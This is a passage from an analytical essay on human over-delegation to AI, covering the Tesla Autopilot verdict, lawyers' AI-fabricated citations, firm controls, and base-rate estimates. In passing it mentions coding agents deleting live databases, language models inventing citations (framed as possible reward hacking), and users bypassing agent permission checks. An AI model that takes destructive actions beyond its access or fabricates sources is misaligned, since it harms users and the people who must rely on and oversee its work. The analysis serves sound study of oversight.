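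In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so the company owes almost $243 million. McGee will not pay his share of this award, according to The Express Tribune. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that he was not a defendant because he had already settled a separate case with the plaintiffs.

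The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because it let McGee use it on a road it was unsuitable for, monitored his hands instead of his eyes, and did not brake for obstacles outside the lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In a motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) replied that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

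McGee's testimony supports the view that he misperceived the risk. "I trusted the technology too much," he told the court, according to AP's *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question*, and he had expected the car to respond if it saw something in front of it. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, so his testimony could not reduce what he owed them, but he had killed a stranger and had reason to prefer an explanation that shared the blame. He had also repeatedly set off Autopilot's inattention warnings, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Drivers reached for dropped phones long before Autopilot existed, so he may not have weighed the risk at all.

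In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and on 9 November was still urging it to vacate the judgment (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

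The punitive damages look the most vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law group, argues in a brief that Florida reserves them for conduct close to manslaughter, and that conduct does not qualify if the company met industry standards and warned its customers. Tesla argues as a fallback that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages against the company, or about $128 million, and that the Constitution limits them to the amount of the compensatory damages. If the court accepted the constitutional argument and left the rest of the verdict alone, Tesla would owe about $85 million in total.

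### Experiments that vary who pays

None of these cases isolates the effect of who bears the loss. A proper test would keep the tool, the task and the effort of checking the same, and randomly assign the loss from an uncaught error to the user or to someone else. Researchers could also tell half the participants the system's true error rate. If informed participants checked less when someone else bore the loss, that would mean shifting the loss reduces checking. If the information increased checking regardless of who bore the loss, that would mean people had been underestimating the risk. Researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in checking from 60% to 50%.

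In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) varied how much users themselves stood to lose. They asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, showed them an AI system's verdict, and let them change their answers. Of the 85 people in the analysis, 40 expected a fixed payment. The other 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for each mistake, 80 cents on half of the reviews and 10 cents on the rest.

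Participants who lost 80 cents for each mistake switched to the AI's correct answers more often than those on fixed pay. They were no better at resisting wrong advice, and participants who lost 10 cents for each mistake were worse at it. The effects were tiny, and overall accuracy was 49% with penalties and 48% without. Participants could not look up the answers, so they could only think harder. More importantly, their mistakes harmed nobody else, so the experiment varied *U* but not *E*.

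The registered experiment *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* also varies the penalty for errors in an object-counting task, but the user still bears that penalty. The design includes asking participants how accurate they think the AI is, which should help distinguish misperceived risk from weak incentives.

Other experiments suggest that people may delegate to escape blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines (2021)*, participants at a German university could delegate a task that determined somebody else's pay. Evaluators judged them less harshly when a machine caused a bad outcome than when they caused it themselves. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans (2024)*, people playing economic games could let an AI system decide for them. In all but one of the games, they delegated more often when the other players could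 not tell, though some of these differences were statistically weak. Delegating also spared them from writing a justification, so they may have had a reason to delegate other than avoiding blame.

### Whose caution liability could restore

Liability is most likely to help where users understand the risk but don't currently bear the losses. In the citation example, a penalty of about $9,500 would make reading every case better for the lawyer than not checking. So would the original $5,000 penalty if courts noticed one fabrication in five instead of one in ten. Heavier fines do much less to change the behavior of users who misjudge the software. A lawyer who thought it invented one citation in 500, when the true rate was one in 50, would have to expect a penalty of about $80,000 before reading every case seemed better than not checking.

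Drivers already risk death or serious injury, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them little extra reason to be careful. Verdicts like *Benavides* are more likely to change how carmakers design the software. Business groups and an insurers' association argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that such verdicts will discourage companies from offering safety features at all. They add that the missing features had drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for nonexistent threats and cause a rear-end collision. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both effects are possible, and one verdict under appeal can't show which is larger.

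Putting all the liability on the maker could also make users less careful. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) model how liability should be shared when a human operator works with an algorithm. They find that a negligence rule, where courts can apply one, generally encourages makers to build good algorithms while leaving operators a reason to exercise judgement. Using a theoretical model, Chen finds that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can reduce excessive autonomy. Regulation can work better for risks so large that no company could pay for the damage.

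Negligence is harder to apply to people who use AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind (2026)* points out that, in English law, a user is negligent only if the harm was foreseeable, and an agent may take hundreds of steps that its user did not anticipate. Users should find it harder to claim that harm was unforeseeable as the risks become better known. *Governing AI Agents (2025)* suggests borrowing from the law on human agents, under which an employer can be liable for carelessly choosing or supervising them. A company that gave an agent its production password could then be liable for that choice, even if nobody foresaw the command that caused the damage.

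Juries may still leave the wrong people paying some of the cost. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in invented cases, including one about lost data. About 36% assigned some of it to the AI system. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of these judgments, depending on the method of calculation, participants moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user instead of assigning all of it to the company that deployed the system.

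In some American states, a victim who bears any fault can recover nothing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care should be liable for all the damages the victim is entitled to, whatever their own share of the fault. Under such a rule, Tesla, which bore 33% of the fault in *Benavides*, could have owed the whole $129 million in compensation.

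## Individual recklessness and institutional control

Someone who believes human caution limits AI autonomy can accept that some drivers sleep at the wheel and some lawyers file AI-written briefs without reading them, but argue that this matters little because each decides for only one car or one case. Hospitals, large firms and regulators decide how AI is used where it could harm many people at once, and they have more to lose and more staff to keep watch. This argument depends on institutions being able to stop their own reckless members.

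An institutional control is a rule, permission or review that an individual user cannot waive. A law firm may require a second lawyer to check every citation before a brief goes out. A company may disable auto-approve on every employee's coding agent, or keep the password to its live database off developers' laptops so that agents running there cannot reach the database. Someone working alone could switch off Claude Code's original approval prompts, so for that person they were not an institutional control. They would be one if an employer locked them on.

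Users can sometimes make a control ineffective even if they cannot waive it. A rule that lawyers must verify AI output works only if they obey it, and a review works only if the reviewer pays attention. Limits on access work without the user's obedience or attention, though somebody has to set them up properly.

### Which law firms get caught

If institutional controls work, lawyers in large firms should file fewer invented citations than lawyers with no one supervising them. Pfefferkorn sorted the firms in her 114 American cases by size. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because some briefs came from more than one firm.

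| Size of firm | Number involved |
|---|---|
| Solo practice | 65 |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 |
| 26 to 100 | 4 |
| 101 to 700 | 5 |
| More than 1,000 | 2 |
| Government office | 2 |

Solo practices and firms of up to 25 lawyers made up about 90% of the total. This may only mean that small practices file most of the briefs, in which case it would not be strong support for the institutional version. Excluding the two government offices, small practices were 116 of the 127 firms. If they file 60% of all AI-assisted briefs, they get caught about seven times as often per brief as larger firms. If they file 91%, the rates are equal, and if they file 95%, larger firms get caught more often.

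Counts of firms don't settle this. According to Above the Law's *Stat of the Week Small Law Is Huge* (2015), which relies on old bar association figures, 95% of American law firms had 20 lawyers or fewer. If that is still roughly right, larger firms are at most 5% of all firms but almost 9% of those in Pfefferkorn's cases. However, a firm with 500 lawyers files far more briefs than a solo practitioner, so it would appear in such cases more often even if each of its lawyers were more careful. A fair comparison needs each group's share of filings, ideally of filings drafted with AI.

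The comparison is also valid only if large firms' mistakes are as likely to be caught as anyone else's. They may be caught more often, because large firms often face opponents who have the resources to look up every citation.

People who represent themselves offer another comparison, since no firm supervises them. They account for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, report that 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one self-represented (pro se) party, compared with about three quarters of civil cases in state courts. Pro se litigants are therefore heavily overrepresented if the recorded cases come mostly from federal courts, but not if most come from state courts. Even clear overrepresentation could be due to their lack of legal training rather than the lack of supervision by a firm.

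The repeat offenders in Pfefferkorn's sample fit the institutional explanation better. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and all of them worked alone or in small firms. One was called out four times within 30 days. Such practices have few people who could take work away from a lawyer after a first mistake. But five is a small number, and her sample ended in October 2025, before some of the most revealing cases from large firms.

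### Large firms with written policies

The two largest firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan. ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms* reports that K&L Gates was one of two firms behind a brief containing "bogus AI research". Morgan & Morgan and another firm filed motions in a suit against Walmart that cited nine cases, eight of them invented by AI, according to Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* (2025). Each filing involved two firms, so either could have assumed that the other had checked it.

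Gordon Rees, which has more than 1,600 lawyers, adopted an AI policy in June 2023, the month of the *Mata* ruling. Two years later, one of its lawyers filed a motion full of fabricated citations and quotations in a hospital's bankruptcy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025) reproduces much of the judge's opinion. The lawyer had taken the case as a favour to a close friend. She had little experience in the field and admitted that she did not have time to make up for it. She told the court that nobody had used generative AI on the motion, and later admitted that this statement was misleading. After learning about the errors, she filed two more documents with misstatements of law and reused one of the fabricated quotations, attributing it to a different case.

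The judge found that the firm had taken reasonable steps and did not sanction it. The lawyer has since left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. In September 2025 the firm had made citation checks mandatory for every pleading, and each lawyer must either do the check or confirm that a colleague on the case has done it.

It is hard to tell whether the new rule works. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes an order of 3 December 2025 in which another judge told Gordon Rees lawyers that some of their citations did not support their claims, and warned them against filing AI-hallucinated ones. The filing at issue may have predated the rule. By February 2026, an opponent in a third dispute was accusing the same partner of reversing the holdings of cases and inventing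 quotations. That was only an allegation, and lawyers misdescribed cases long before they used AI.

Another firm, with roughly 440 lawyers, had weakened its controls before they failed. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes the firm's part in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, which an Illinois court ruled on in December 2025. The firm had once required approval from its leadership and IT department before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time of the filing, it asked only that the lawyer "meticulously review" the output, a rule that a lawyer could break by doing nothing. The lawyer who drafted the filing had published an article about the dangers of unverified AI, and another court had sanctioned her over a motion with at least 12 invalid citations.

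In 2026, a New York lawyer similarly admitted that he had negligently failed to verify what AI gave him and had broken his firm's policy that lawyers personally review and confirm such material (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026).

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in New York, had stricter controls than any of these. In an April 2026 letter to a bankruptcy court, the firm said that its lawyers get access to generative AI only after completing two tracked training modules, which teach them to "trust nothing and verify everything" (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The firm also had a separate process for reviewing citations. An emergency motion still went to court with AI hallucinations in it, which the opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found. Sullivan & Cromwell said that its AI policy had not been followed and that the citation review had missed the errors. Its corrections cover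 21 paragraphs of the motion, though it attributed some of the mistakes wholly or partly to people.

The letter is the firm's own account, and the firm had reason to describe its policies as rigorous. But if the account is accurate, more training would not obviously have helped. The training requirement was the only control lawyers could not bypass, and it only restricted who could use the tools. It was still up to the people working on an urgent motion to read the cases.

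Adding people does not necessarily add checks. In February 2026, the judge in a Kansas patent suit brought by Lexos Media found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated citations had broken the rule on reasonable inquiry (Thyagarajan, *US court sanctions lawyers for filing AI-generated fake case laws*). If two lawyers each miss 10% of false citations and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, but 10% get past if the second lawyer signs because the first one has.

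Some courts have imposed institutional controls of their own. Wang (2025), in *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, requires parties before her in the federal court in Colorado to certify in every filing whether they used generative AI. White & Case's *Verify Guide Train Lessons From Emerging Attorney AI Misuse Case Law* (2026) cites a similar order from a Florida court. Demir notes that Texas has proposed requiring everyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. In May 2026 a judge in Maine went further and ordered a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent more errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

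Lawyers cannot waive a required certification, but they can sign it without checking anything. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand AI's unreliability and file false citations anyway. If courts automatically looked up every citation when a brief arrived, no lawyer could skip the check. This check would catch invented cases, but not most invented holdings.

These failures do not show that firms' controls are useless, because only the failures become public. Suppose lawyers at a large firm draft 1,000 briefs with the software from the earlier example. About 332 would contain a fabrication. If the firm's review caught 95% of those, it would stop about 315, and about 17 would reach a court. Outsiders would see only those 17, so the firm would appear to keep breaking its own policy.

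The cases show that a policy is poor evidence of a limit on autonomy. The claim that institutional caution limits autonomy would be seriously weakened if staff routinely ignored sensible limits without consequence. In these cases staff ignored the limits, but there were consequences once someone outside the firm noticed.

### Agents with access to live systems

The best-documented database losses are weak evidence about large institutions, because Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane had nobody above them to impose a limit. Some of the later controls came from their suppliers, Replit and Railway, and protect even customers who never think about the risk.

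The outage that reportedly followed changes by Amazon's own coding agent is more relevant, because Amazon has strong reasons to protect its live systems and plenty of staff to do it. A few engineers may have been able to give the agent that much freedom on their own authority, which would mean the company had left the decision to individuals, or managers may have approved it, which would mean the institution itself had delegated too much. Amazon's explanation, "user error", fits either possibility, so the outage is weak evidence against the claim that institutional caution limits autonomy, though it hardly supports that claim.

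Even a well-designed access limit depends on somebody knowing what the access allows, and nobody at PocketOS knew. In a company with hundreds of access tokens, one overlooked token could defeat the purpose of restricting all the others.

### When the institution wants more delegation

Institutions can also press for less checking. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can examine before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

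The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, by the company's own labels. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, while the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and software reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half.

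For every 100 pull requests before the push, there were about 310 at the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to roughly 99, while the number people reviewed more than doubled, from about 89 to about 211. The unreviewed number grew because there was much more code, not because developers were reviewing less overall. The company eventually sent some of the code through AI review and automatic approval.

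He and colleagues cannot say how much of this the target caused, because everyone in the company faced the same target and there was no comparison group. Output rose only about 10% when the target was announced, and much more as individual developers started using AI and gained experience with it. AI tools might have overwhelmed the reviewers even without the target.

It is also unclear whether the company delegated too much. If unreviewed changes had been much worse, developers would probably have had to undo more of them, but the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures can miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and the share of reversals falls as the number of new changes grows. Under the checking test, the company may have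 been right to stop reading small, easily reversed changes. The study is better evidence that an institution can loosen its limits under a production target than that this company loosened them too far.

Other companies have pushed AI use without setting a numerical target. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who would not adopt the tools. Requiring employees to use AI doesn't forbid them from checking its output, but those who have to produce more in the same hours have less time to check, whatever the written policy requires.

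Staff can also escape a company's limits by using tools it has not approved, so its list of permitted tools may cover only part of what they use. An administrator who locks the settings on the firm's coding agent has no control over a chatbot on an employee's phone. The court cases may include examples, though they don't establish that any of the tools was unapproved or how common unapproved use is. The New York lawyer could not remember which AI tool had produced his false citations, and the Gordon Rees lawyer said that somebody other than an associate at the firm had used AI on her motion. Sullivan & Cromwell did not name the tool in its letter, so the firm's training requirement may or may not have covered it.

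### Private cars and driverless taxis

Individuals control the use of autonomy in some cars, and institutions control it in others. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving to private owners, and each owner decides, minute by minute, how closely to watch the road. With driverless taxis, the operator decides where and when the cars run, and in California it needs state permits before it can carry the public without a driver. A passenger who falls asleep in the back isn't over-delegating, because nobody relies on passengers to prevent a crash.

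The two systems also place the burden of proof on different parties. A taxi operator has to satisfy regulators before its cars go out without drivers, while a carmaker can sell driver assistance until regulators show that something is wrong with it. NHTSA's two investigations of Full Self-Driving each cover around three million vehicles that people already own. California took more than four years to act on Tesla's advertising, but it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, within weeks of a crash in which one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

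Permits do not guarantee safety. The regulator had already permitted Cruise's driverless operation when that crash happened, and withdrew permission afterward. Comparing the two groups' crash rates would not isolate the effect of permits, because driverless taxis also use different equipment and stay in areas their operators choose.

Private cars also have some institutional controls, such as Tesla's cabin camera and the lockout after repeated alerts, but a single driver can defeat the camera. Many people in a company would have to cooperate to put an unlicensed driverless taxi on the road, and the regulator could remove the whole fleet.

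### The version that survives

The argument that institutional caution limits AI autonomy is most convincing where an institution decides what a system can access, as with separated databases, or whether it may operate at all, as with driverless taxis. It is much less convincing where the institution tells individuals to check the AI's work, because this relies on the same people whose attention lapses. The case for access limits rests more on how they work than on measured results, since nobody has counted the accidents they prevented.

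The reply about reckless individuals is therefore only partly right. Institutions can make one person's recklessness harmless if they choose to, but a company that needs its staff to produce twice as much may not. People with no employer also make many consequential decisions. A solo lawyer can lose a client's case, a founder can delete customers' records, and the owner of a private car can kill a stranger. Only courts, vendors and regulators impose institutional controls on them.

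## How common over-delegation is

The argument that human caution does not limit autonomy holds only if people often give AI systems too much autonomy, or if doing so has serious consequences. Most of the evidence about drivers, lawyers and developers comes from failures that somebody noticed. A list of those failures can't give the base rate, which is the share of all uses that involve over-delegation, because it doesn't include the total number of uses. A thousand briefs with invented citations would be 20% of 5,000 AI-assisted briefs but only 0.002% of 50 million. The list also leaves out failures that nobody noticed and cases where people over-delegated but nothing went wrong.

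### An estimate with invented numbers

Suppose people have filed 1.5 million court documents written with AI, and courts have caught 1,000 that contain fabrications. Both numbers are invented, though the second is close to the 1,058 American cases that Charlotin had recorded by the start of June 2026. The share of filings that nobody checked is then

*u* = *C* / (*N* × *k* × *q*)

where *C* is the number of filings caught, *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *k* is the share of filings with fabrications that courts catch, and *q* is the chance that an unchecked filing contains a fabrication. In the earlier example of a brief with 20 citations, *q* was about one in three.

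| Share caught (*k*) | Filings with a fabrication | True rate | Share left unchecked (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.67% | 2% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 6.7% | 20% |

So the same 1,000 cases could come from a small careless minority or from a fifth of all filings going unchecked. In both rows, two thirds of the unchecked filings contain no fabrication, so even a perfect detector of fabrications would miss most of the people who didn't check.

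The formula assumes that checking removes every fabrication. If a check catches only 95% of fabrications, about 1.7% of filings would contain one even if everyone checked. A true rate of 0.67% would then be no evidence of over-delegation, and a rate of 6.7% would mean about 16% of filings went unchecked.

*N* is hard to estimate. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers use AI in legal research, but a lawyer who used it once last year may count the same as one who uses it for every brief. *q* depends on the software. At the error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, *q* would be about 74%, and the unchecked share in the table would fall to 0.9% or 9%.

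The least certain quantity is *k*. Opposing lawyers have a good reason to look for false citations, but they don't always find them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California appeal that ended in a $10,000 fine, the opposing lawyers learned of the fabrications only after the court demanded an explanation, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. In another case, a court urged lawyers to report citation errors because "the risk is too great that such errors will persist undetected".

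Researchers may never learn of a fabrication, even if a judge notices it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear on Westlaw. Of Charlotin's American cases in June 2026, about 720 were federal and only about 340 were from state courts. UNC Law Library counted fewer cases overall in the main commercial databases, with 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw carrying a warning about suspect citations.

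### One case in 41,000

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports one documented hallucination per 41,000 US court cases, or about 0.002%, which makes the problem look tiny. Clio compared about 955 known US cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 in Docket Alarm, a database of court records. It acknowledges that the first number includes only hallucinations that somebody caught, and that the second includes cases in which nobody used AI. Clio also sells AI research tools to lawyers, so it benefits if they consider the risk manageable.

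The denominator is also an odd selection of cases. State courts took in 64.6 million cases in 2022, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Court Statistics Project releases trial court caseload trends* (2024). If that pace continued, 40 million is about a fifth of the cases filed over the period.

Adding the missing cases would make hallucinations look even rarer, at about one in 220,000, but it would not make the figure more useful. Traffic infractions made up about 46% of incoming state cases in 2024, according to the State Justice Institute's *Court Statistics Project Releases Data*, and few people file legal briefs to contest them. The National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* reports that recent growth in state civil filings has come mainly from contract, small-claims and debt cases. An increase in debt-collection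 suits could therefore lower Clio's rate even if no one checked more carefully.

Federal courts allow a better comparison because they account for most of the known cases and their caseload is well documented. They received 290,896 civil cases in the year to September 2024 and 303,563 in the following year, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, Terminated, and Pending*. At that pace, they would have received about a million between January 2023 and May 2026.

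Figures from *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) can narrow the denominator further. Since the release of ChatGPT, pro se plaintiffs have filed an average of 6,423 federal civil cases a quarter, excluding prisoners' petitions. Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints from two large categories of cases. Among complaints that litigants wrote freely rather than on a court's standard form, the share with such signs was 13.9 percentage points above the pre-ChatGPT baseline.

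| Denominator | Approximate number of cases | Known cases with hallucinations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cases in Docket Alarm | 40 million | 955 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Federal civil cases | 1 million | 720 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Federal civil cases with a pro se plaintiff | 88,000 | 430 | 1 in 200 |
| Those drafted with AI | 12,000 | 430 | 1 in 28 |

The last two rows are rough estimates. They assume that pro se litigants account for 60% of the federal cases on Charlotin's list, the same share as in his American cases overall, and that 13.9% of all pro se plaintiffs used AI. The 430 cases probably include some prisoners and pro se defendants, whom the denominators leave out, and people who used AI only after filing their complaint. One in 28 is therefore probably too high as a rate of known hallucinations. But fabrications that nobody caught would make the true rate higher, and the choice of denominator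 alone changes the result more than a thousandfold.

### Counting invented references in science

Researchers have come closer to a true rate in science, because they can look up every reference in a large body of papers without waiting for complaints. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references were impossible to match even before language models became popular, usually because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinations.

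By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, an archive of preprints mainly in physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. The invented references seem to be spread across many authors who let one or two through. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Authors who let invented references through tended to have published less than their peers.

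The study also suggests that checking by others misses most made-up references. An estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references got past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically audit reference lists. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of hallucinated references were still there when a journal published the paper. Courts may catch more, since opposing lawyers can check each other's citations.

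Estimates of how many references are fabricated depend heavily on the method, even with millions of papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes another study, in which Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated about twice that number in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, in August 2025 alone. One likely reason for the difference is that Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a standard identifier, which many invented references may lack. Both studies found a steep rise. In Topaz and colleagues' data, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

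### Measuring inattention in cars

Crash reports make it look as if drivers stop watching the road more often than they do, because inattention makes a crash more likely. Suppose drivers look away for 5% of the time that Autopilot is on, and are 20 times as likely to crash while they do. Inattentive drivers would then account for about half of the crashes, which is about ten times the share of time that drivers spend looking away. The reports can still show how harmful inattention is, which surveys can't.

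Surveys reach drivers who have never crashed, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. They also usually count how many drivers over-delegate, not how much time they spend doing it. The Autopilot users who told IIHS that they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving might look away constantly or only for a few seconds on an empty road.

Researchers can avoid both problems by putting cameras in volunteers' cars to record where drivers look on ordinary trips, including uneventful ones. But drivers who know a camera is recording them may behave better than usual, and people who sleep at the wheel are unlikely to volunteer. A study of a few dozen drivers could easily include none of them. The AAA Foundation's experiment, which used first-time users with a researcher in the car, is weak evidence of how an owner behaves when commuting alone.

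Carmakers may already have better data. Tesla's cabin camera monitors drivers on ordinary trips. If the company keeps the results, it could report the share of Full Self-Driving hours in which the driver was looking away from the road. That figure would still miss some drivers whose eyes the camera can't see.

### A million actions by AI agents

The broadest figures on AI agents come from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' software made through its public interface for developers. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

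The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, in 80% of the calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

Anthropic says "appeared" because Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was nearly always right when it classified an action as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages processes a lot of human writing, but no human supervises it. The figures for human involvement are therefore upper limits on the supervision Claude could detect. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see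 it, and some of the riskiest actions seem to have been tests.

Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This does not show that people supervise less when more is at stake, because a simple task, such as deleting a database, can do more harm than a complex one.

These percentages don't measure how common over-delegation is. An agent without any safeguard may only be sorting files that nobody needs, and having a safeguard doesn't mean having the right one, as happened at PocketOS. The percentages also don't show whether a person approved the 0.8% of actions that were irreversible. Since 27% of calls had no apparent human involvement, people could have approved all of those actions or none of them.

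Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, there can be many of them. If a service handled 100 million tool calls a day (an invented figure) and 0.8% were irreversible, that would be 800,000 irreversible actions a day. If one in 10,000 of those caused a $20,000 loss, losses would total $1.6 million a day.

Counting single actions also makes long tasks look safer than they are. If irreversible actions occurred at random, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, like answering customers, so many coding agents may never take one while an email agent takes them routinely. Anthropic notes that sampling by tool call gives extra weight to work with many steps, particularly programming, which made up nearly half of the sample. The results therefore describe the average action, not the average user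 or company.

### What a better study would record

To measure over-delegation, a study would have to select uses at random, before anyone knew how they turned out. In law, researchers could draw 3,000 filings from court records, including those of state trial courts, and look up every citation. If 2% contained a fabrication, the estimated rate would be accurate to within about half a percentage point. The sample would also give a rough value for *k*. Of the 60 or so filings with a fabrication, the courts would have caught about six if *k* were 10%, and probably none or one if it were 1%.

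Software could do some of the searching but not all of it. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal databases, it found 84% of the errors they had planted in excerpts from briefs, but 59% of the passages it flagged were fine. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary filings, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms, and people would have to check the flags.

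Researchers would also have to decide how to count citations that they can neither confirm nor rule out. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested citations written by language models and put 9.37% of the legal ones in this group, almost 100 times the share for academic citations. If only 1% of citations were clearly fabricated, counting a doubtful share that large as fabricated would raise the rate to about 10%. A second sample, of filings from before ChatGPT, would help because lawyers made citation errors then too. Liu and colleagues' software found more than ten in briefs from 2012 to 2021.

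The study would need to measure the software's reliability separately. If invented citations became less common in court, the software might have improved or lawyers might be checking more. To tell these apart, researchers could give the same software similar tasks and grade its output before anyone corrects it.

They would then need to observe the checking itself. A legal database's logs could show whether a lawyer opened each cited case before filing, and a coding tool's logs could show whether a developer looked at the changed files. Asking people is easier but much less reliable, partly because many won't answer. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) describes a survey of 502 randomly chosen federal judges, of whom only 112 replied. Just over 60% of those had used generative AI. If nothing is known about the judges who didn't reply, the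 true share among all 502 could be anywhere from about 13% to 91%. Lawyers asked about unchecked filings would have even more reason not to reply.

Finally, researchers would need estimates of how much loss an error could have caused, who would have borne it, and how long a check would have taken. The people making these estimates should not know the outcome, since it could bias them. High-stakes uses are probably rare, so researchers should include more of them than a random sample would and correct for this when calculating the overall rate. They could then apply the checking test to each use and report how often people over-delegate and how much loss they risk by doing so.

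### Common and cheap, or rare and costly

Evidence that over-delegation does serious harm is easier to find than evidence that it is common. A list of failures gives a minimum for the total harm, but it can't show how often failures occur without a count of all uses. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appears to have played a role. Those deaths are serious harm even if nearly all Autopilot users watch the road nearly all the time.

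The evidence that over-delegation is common is weaker. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so unchecked use of coding agents is common, but nobody has published how many of those sessions put anything valuable at risk. The scientific references are better evidence, because looking up a title takes seconds and thousands of authors evidently didn't do it. For court filings, the evidence doesn't show whether the unchecked share is closer to 2% or 20%.

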